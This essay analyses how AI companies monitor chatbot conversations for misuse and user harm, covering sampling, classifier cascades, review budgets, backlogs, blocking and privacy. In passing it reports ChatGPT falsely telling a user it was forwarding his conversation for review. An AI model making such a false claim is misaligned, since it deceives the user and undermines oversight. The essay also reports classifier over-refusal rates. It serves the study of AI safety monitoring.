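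Journalists have worked with much smaller samples. The Washington Post used software to analyse 47,000 English ChatGPT conversations and had people review a random 500, according to *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*. If reviewers find no example of a given harm in 500 conversations, they can rule out only rates above about one in 167. OpenAI reportedly has hundreds of contractors reading ChatGPT transcripts, but *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) says they do this to improve the model's answers.

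Legal duties are still light. California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. From 2027, operators must report every year on how they refer users to crisis services and on their procedures for suicide and self-harm, according to JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. An earlier draft, reproduced by LegiPlex, would also have required regular third-party audits. Two California bills from 2026, AB 2023 and SB 1119, would require annual independent audits to protect children, according to the state's Senate Judiciary Committee. *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has asked chatbot companies how they measure harm after release.

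An auditor could check whether a company has the required procedures without reading any conversations. To measure harm, the auditor would need access to a random sample of conversations, and regulators would have to decide how large the sample should be and which conversations a company may leave out.

### Common harms, trends and missed cases

Random samples work well for harms that are common enough to appear many times in the sample. If 1% of conversations contain a certain harm, a sample of 10,000 gives a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. With 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues could measure a much rarer harm. Their estimate that 0.048% of conversations showed evidence of distorted beliefs has a 95% range of 0.045% to 0.052%, not counting mistakes by the model that graded the conversations.

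Trends are easier to measure than levels, because steady errors affect every month equally. Suppose the true rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a classifier catches every case but also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In monthly samples of 100,000, flags rise from about 200 to about 300. Both totals are too high, but the increase is too large to be chance. If the company had changed its classifier between the two months, it would need to run the new version on both samples before comparing them.

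Random samples can also reveal what a company's classifiers miss. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate each conversation in a random sample for how concerning it was, then compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The ratings and flags mostly agreed, but the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged job applications and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters. User complaints can't replace this kind of check. At Pinterest, the prevalence of rule-breaking content was only weakly correlated with the number of confirmed user reports.

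A company can measure how many harmful conversations its classifiers miss by having people read a random sample of the unflagged ones. If five in a sample of 10,000 are harmful, a service with 100 million conversations a day is missing about 50,000 a day. With only five cases, the true number could be between about 16,000 and 117,000, but the classifiers would need work even at the low end of that range.

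## How should a monitoring budget be divided?

A company that monitors its model for misuse and harm to users should choose which conversations to review based on whether it wants to measure harm or stop it. Measuring harm requires reading many conversations that look harmless, because nobody knows how much harm the classifiers miss. If the company wants to stop harm, reviewers should read the conversations where they are most likely to prevent something serious.

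### Ten severe conversations in ten million

Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, ten of which involve severe harm, and its reviewers can read 1,000 a day. If they read conversations at random, they will find 0.001 severe cases a day, or about one every three years. If a classifier flags 10,000 conversations, including nine of the ten severe ones, and reviewers pick at random from those, they will find 0.9 a day. That is 900 times as many, even though 99.9% of the flags are false alarms.

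A second, more accurate classifier could rank the queue. The table assumes that its top 1,000 conversations include eight of the nine severe ones.

| Which conversations people review | Reviews per day | Severe cases found per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from all conversations | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Random, from the flagged queue | 1,000 | 0.9 |
| Random, from the flagged queue | 2,000 | 1.8 |
| Top of the queue, as ranked by a second classifier | 1,000 | 8 |
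| The whole queue | 10,000 | 9 |

Ranking the queue helps far more than doubling the staff. Reducing false alarms would also help. If the first classifier flagged 40,000 conversations to catch the same nine, random review of the queue would find only about 0.2 severe conversations a day, and the company would need four times as many reviewers to get back to 0.9. Only the arrangement in the first row could find the tenth severe conversation, and it almost certainly wouldn't.

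### The best split for measuring harm

To measure total harm, the company can divide its conversations into strata, review a random sample from each, and weight the results as an auditor would. Suppose a stratum has N conversations, the harm they do has a standard deviation of σ, and each review costs c. For a fixed budget, the most precise estimate comes from setting

number of reviews in the stratum ∝ N × σ/√c.

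A stratum with n reviews adds N²σ²/n to the variance of the estimated total, so one more review there reduces the variance by about N²σ²/n². The variance is lowest for a given budget when the last dollar spent in each stratum reduces it by the same amount, so N²σ²/(n²c) must be equal across strata. Solving for n gives the rule that n should be proportional to Nσ/√c.

In the example, the two strata are the flagged queue and everything else. If the company's only goal is to count severe conversations, N × σ is roughly the square root of the product of N and the number of severe conversations, or about 300 for the queue and 3,160 for the rest. If all reviews cost the same, about 87 of the 1,000 should go to the queue and 913 to unflagged conversations. A company that wanted to stop harm would split them almost the opposite way, with most reviews going to the queue.

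Even the best split gives a useless estimate from one day of reviews. The true number is ten severe conversations a day, and the estimate's standard error is about 109, compared with 316 for a simple random sample. After a full year of reviews, the standard error of the daily average would still be about six.

A heavy tail also makes σ hard to estimate, because its value depends mostly on cases the company may never have seen. Suppose the nine severe conversations in the queue cost $1,000 each and the one outside it costs $1 million. The rule would then assign almost every review to the unflagged conversations. But a company that had found no harm in its past samples of those conversations would estimate their σ as zero, and the same rule would assign them no reviews. It is safer to set a minimum number of reviews for every stratum.

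### The best order for stopping harm

For stopping harm, a company should rank cases by the harm that a review is expected to avert for each minute it takes:

priority = chance that the case is real × harm if it is × share that review can still prevent ÷ minutes needed.

Here are four invented cases in order of priority.

| Case | Chance it is real | Harm if real | Share still preventable | Minutes | Harm averted per minute |
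|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll fraud planned for tomorrow | 5% | $100,000 | 90% | 5 | $900 |
| Fraud ring using many accounts | 20% | $500,000 | 40% | 60 | $667 |
| Data theft, nearly complete | 95% | $2 million | 0.5% | 30 | $317 |
| Small refund scam | 90% | $200 | 50% | 1 | $90 |

A queue sorted by the classifier's confidence would put the payroll fraud last. Sorting by potential harm would put the data theft first, although it's too late to prevent most of that damage.

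The severity column matters more when the tail is heavier. If all the harms in a queue are within a factor of two or three of each other, sorting by confidence alone loses little. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, as they do here, using a severity guess that is off by a factor of ten is still much better than ignoring severity.

### Cheap classifiers first

Companies usually run a cheap classifier on everything and a more expensive one on whatever it flags. If the first costs a hundredth of a cent per conversation and the second costs one cent, screening the 10 million conversations in stages costs $1,100 a day. Running the second classifier on all of them would cost $100,000.

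The drawback is that the second classifier can't recover severe conversations that the first one missed. In the example, the first catches nine of the ten severe conversations and the second keeps eight of those nine, so together they catch 80%. The company should therefore set the first classifier to flag generously and leave the later stages to remove the false alarms.

Published figures on real costs are scarce. At the price Anthropic gave for its Clio tool, summarising and grouping all 10 million conversations would cost about $4,900 a day. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers block help with chemical, biological and similar weapons in real time. Anthropic reported that the first version, from early 2025, increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

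A version from January 2026, which works in stages, used about one-fortieth of the computing needed to run a large classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. If these rates applied to the 10 million conversations, the first version would refuse an extra 38,000 a day and the newer one about 5,000. Both versions cover only a few subjects, so a company that added separate classifiers for fraud, hacking and self-harm would also add their false alarms.

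### Signals that pick out the worst accounts

In a study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues found that the highest-risk users were "not always the loudest or the most prolific". A company can easily miss the less active ones if it spends its reviews on the busiest offenders, who set off the most alarms.

The number of attack techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk, but some individual techniques were more informative. Stealing stored passwords and planting hidden controls on web servers, for example, were each three to five times as common in the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. If 5% of all accounts were highest-risk, 15% to 25% of the accounts a reviewer picked for using one of these techniques would be highest-risk. Picking accounts that used some method of avoiding security software could raise the share from 5% to only about 6%, because 84.4% of all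 accounts did so.

In response, Anthropic expanded its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores, and it is developing signals for AI agents that carry out many stages of an attack by themselves. These signals will be less precise among ordinary customers than in the study, where all 832 accounts were malicious. For example, a system administrator who logs in to remote computers all day may look a lot like an intruder.

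Investigating whole accounts can reveal more than reading flagged conversations one at a time. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an investigation of AI-generated social media posts uncovered a much broader operation, with a supposed Israeli expert institute, copied academic work and an index of "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The posts were worth investigating mainly because they led to many other accounts. But the campaign seems to have reached small audiences. Judged by expected harm averted, investigating a cruder operation that was emptying people's bank accounts would probably have been a better use of time.

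OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. Neither this count nor the case studies in threat reports show how much harm the investigations prevented or what they cost.

Account-level review is also the only way to catch harm that builds up over weeks, and it takes a lot of reading. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who came to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Reading that much at 250 words a minute takes about 67 hours. If each of the 1,000 daily reviews in the example takes two minutes, this one account would occupy the whole team for two days.

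Adler found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so software could have picked out the passages worth reading. When Brooks tried to report the problem in the chat, ChatGPT falsely claimed it was passing the conversation to OpenAI for review.

### When reviewers fall behind

OpenAI has said that when it detects users who are planning to harm others, a small team reviews their conversations and can ban the accounts. If the team finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content.

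A small team can easily fall behind. One person spending 15 seconds on each message would need more than 500 eight-hour days to review a million.

The order of review matters even more once a backlog forms. In the example, the classifier flags 10,000 conversations a day and reviewers can read 1,000. If they read them in order of arrival, the backlog grows by 9,000 a day, and a conversation flagged after one month will wait about nine months. The team would still find 0.9 severe cases a day, but nearly all of them would be months old. If it reviewed only the current day's flags and left the rest unread, it would find the same number in time to act.

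Some harms happen too fast even for same-day review, and only automatic blocking can prevent them. Anthropic reports that hackers linked to ShinyHunters went from first access to bulk data theft within hours at one company, and took about three hours to turn a single stolen login token into full control of another victim's cloud systems. But one of the same hackers used a stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A review one day after the key was stolen could have prevented most of those attacks.

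Late review can therefore prevent further crimes by repeat offenders, but not a single crime that is carried out quickly. It also produces examples for training better classifiers, although a company doesn't need to read every old flag to get them.

Finding a case helps only if somebody acts on it. Chakarian reports a failure at this step in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. A company should count a review as preventing harm only when it leads to a warning, a ban or some other action in time.

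OpenAI said in October 2026 that it was working with mental health and violence prevention experts on automated ways to intervene earlier, according to *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The company also said it had referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement in the third quarter, or about two a day. It gave no baseline, as *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out. To judge the company's monitoring, outsiders would need to know how many conversations the classifiers flagged, how many were read by a person, how long each flag waited, and how many referrals turned out to be justified. OpenAI plans to begin publishing a Community Safety Report in early 2027, which could include these figures.

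### When to change the model instead

A company can also spend money on changing the model, for example by retraining it to refuse a kind of request or to flatter users less. Such a change affects every conversation, including those that no classifier would flag, whereas reviewers can stop only the cases they read.

Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million conversations do some harm, and the same money could pay for either 1,000 reviews or retraining that prevents a random 20% of the harmful conversations. If conversations were ranked perfectly by harm, reviewers could stop the worst 1% of the harmful ones. The table shows the share of total harm each option prevents on average.

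| Severity among harmful conversations | Reviewers stop all of the worst 1% | Reviewers stop half of the worst 1% | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 6% | 3% | 20% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 22% | 11% | 20% |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 66% | 33% | 20% |

If severity is thin tailed, the company should retrain the model, because even perfect reviewers would leave 94% of the harm untouched. Under a power law, perfect review is better than retraining when the tail exponent is below about 1.5. If the reviewers miss half of the worst cases or reach them too late, review is better only when the exponent is below about 1.25.

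The comparison slightly understates the value of retraining. A company has to pay reviewers every day, while a change to the model can keep working for months, until users find a way around it or the company releases a new version. The company should keep moving money into changes to the model as long as the next dollar prevents more harm there than in the review queue.

This favours changing the model to reduce wrong answers, flattery and other small harms with many victims. It favours using review to catch fraud and hacking, where a few operations may do much of the damage and the requests often look like ordinary work.

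When the worst case is a catastrophe, blocking becomes the better choice again, because a reviewer who arrives late can't undo the harm. Suppose the ranked queue lets reviewers find eight of the ten severe conversations each day, but only four in time to stop them. Blocking every conversation as soon as the first classifier flagged it would stop nine, but would also interrupt almost 10,000 harmless conversations.

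Whether stopping the five additional cases justifies the interruptions depends on how harmful the cases are. If each is a $1,000 fraud, blocking saves another $5,000 a day, or about 50 cents for each person it wrongly interrupts. Many users would rather run the risk. If each has a one in a million chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people, blocking prevents another 0.5 expected deaths a day, or one for every 20,000 wrongful interruptions. Most people would probably accept that many interruptions, although the one in a million figure is a guess.

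Companies reserve real-time blocking for a few hazards. On its most capable models, Anthropic automatically blocks requests for ransomware and for help with mass data theft. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes the company's efforts to detect, block and report sexual images of children. Such images are illegal whatever the user intends, so a company can block them without judging motives, which makes blocking them much easier to justify than blocking an edited invoice.

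Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is also changing ChatGPT to give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them, even where other websites have the information. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, notes that the limits apply "regardless of a user's age". They also apply whatever the user's reason for asking, so historians and journalists will get less detail too. Since the information is available elsewhere, the limits may only slightly reduce the help an attacker can get. But a mass shooting can kill many people, and limiting everyone's access means OpenAI doesn't have to work out which of the many curious users is dangerous.

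### Keeping some reviews random

Targeted review finds only the harms reviewers look for. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators used to search for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress, so the company didn't see how many disturbing conversations were taking place. Assigning more reviewers to the same harms wouldn't have revealed the problem.

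A small random sample probably would have. Suppose the company in the example sets aside 100 of its 1,000 daily reviews for conversations chosen at random. In the Claude.ai survey, 0.076% of conversations had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. At that rate, the random sample would include about two such conversations a month, with a 90% chance of at least one. The reviewers would still have to recognise the problem, so they would need broader instructions than a list of known offences.

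With the random sample, the company misses at most 10% of the severe cases it would otherwise find. If reviewers pick from the flagged queue at random, they find 0.81 a day instead of 0.9, or about 33 fewer a year. If they work from a ranked list, they miss fewer, because they skip only the 100 lowest-ranked cases they would have reviewed.

Ten per cent is a reasonable place to start, but no formula supports that exact figure. The share should be larger after the company releases a new model or a new feature, when the old classifiers are most likely to be designed for the wrong things.

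A sample of this size is too small to help with the rarest harms. Of the ten severe conversations each day, the classifier misses one, and 100 random reviews a day would include a missed one about once in 270 years. The company could have a language model read a million random unflagged conversations a day for roughly $490 at Clio's price, and that sample would include a missed severe conversation about once every ten days. But if the model wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless conversations, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, enough to occupy the whole human team.

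User complaints can also reveal harms that nobody is looking for, and they cost little to collect. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content from ChatGPT through OpenAI's European web form. With only 20 reports, the true share that goes unanswered could be from about 75% to nearly 100%. Even 75% would mean that OpenAI was neglecting a cheap source of information.

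### False alarms and privacy

In the example, the first classifier wrongly flags almost 10,000 conversations a day, or about 3.6 million a year. The user never notices a wrong flag if another classifier clears the conversation within a second, but may lose access to their work if the company automatically bans the account.

The consequences should therefore grow with the strength of the evidence. OpenAI plans something like this for violence. ChatGPT will be more careful with information that people could misuse when recent chats show warning signs, and it may end the chat when a user seems fixated on hurting someone. Anthropic has a verification programme that lets security professionals keep using its models for hacking work that would otherwise look suspicious. The programme reduces the burden on legitimate users, but it gives criminals a reason to pose as professionals.

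The loss of privacy depends on whose conversations reviewers read, as well as how many. If reviewers chose 1,000 of 10 million conversations at random, each conversation would have a 0.01% chance of being read, and someone with 500 conversations a year would have about a 5% chance that a stranger read at least one. If reviewers chose from the flagged queue, they would read just as many conversations but would repeatedly select the same kinds of people. A nurse whose questions about overdoses triggered a false alarm every week would have a 10% chance of review each time and a more than 99% chance of at least one review over a year.

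Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that the people who read ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models can see sensitive personal information. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data has the duty to tell users. A company could reduce the intrusion by showing reviewers a summary like Clio's first and letting them open the full conversation only when the summary gives them a reason to.

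Fear of having their conversations read could itself harm users. Some people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, including that they want to die. If they expect a stranger or the police to read their messages, some may stop talking to the chatbot without finding anyone else to confide in. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

The conflict between false alarms and missed cases is sharpest when a company considers calling the police. In February 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, killed eight people and wounded at least 25. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that employees had discussed the suspect's conversations months earlier. A referral would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack. OpenAI had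 already found the case through its monitoring, so a larger review budget would not have changed the outcome.

A lower threshold for referring users to the police might prevent more attacks. Suppose that one in 1,000 users with similar logs would go on to kill eight people, and that the police could always prevent it. Referring all 1,000 would save eight lives, but officers would also question 999 people who were never going to attack anyone, some of them teenagers or people in a mental health crisis. Requiring an imminent risk would spare most of those 999, but it would also miss an attacker who writes about violence months in advance.
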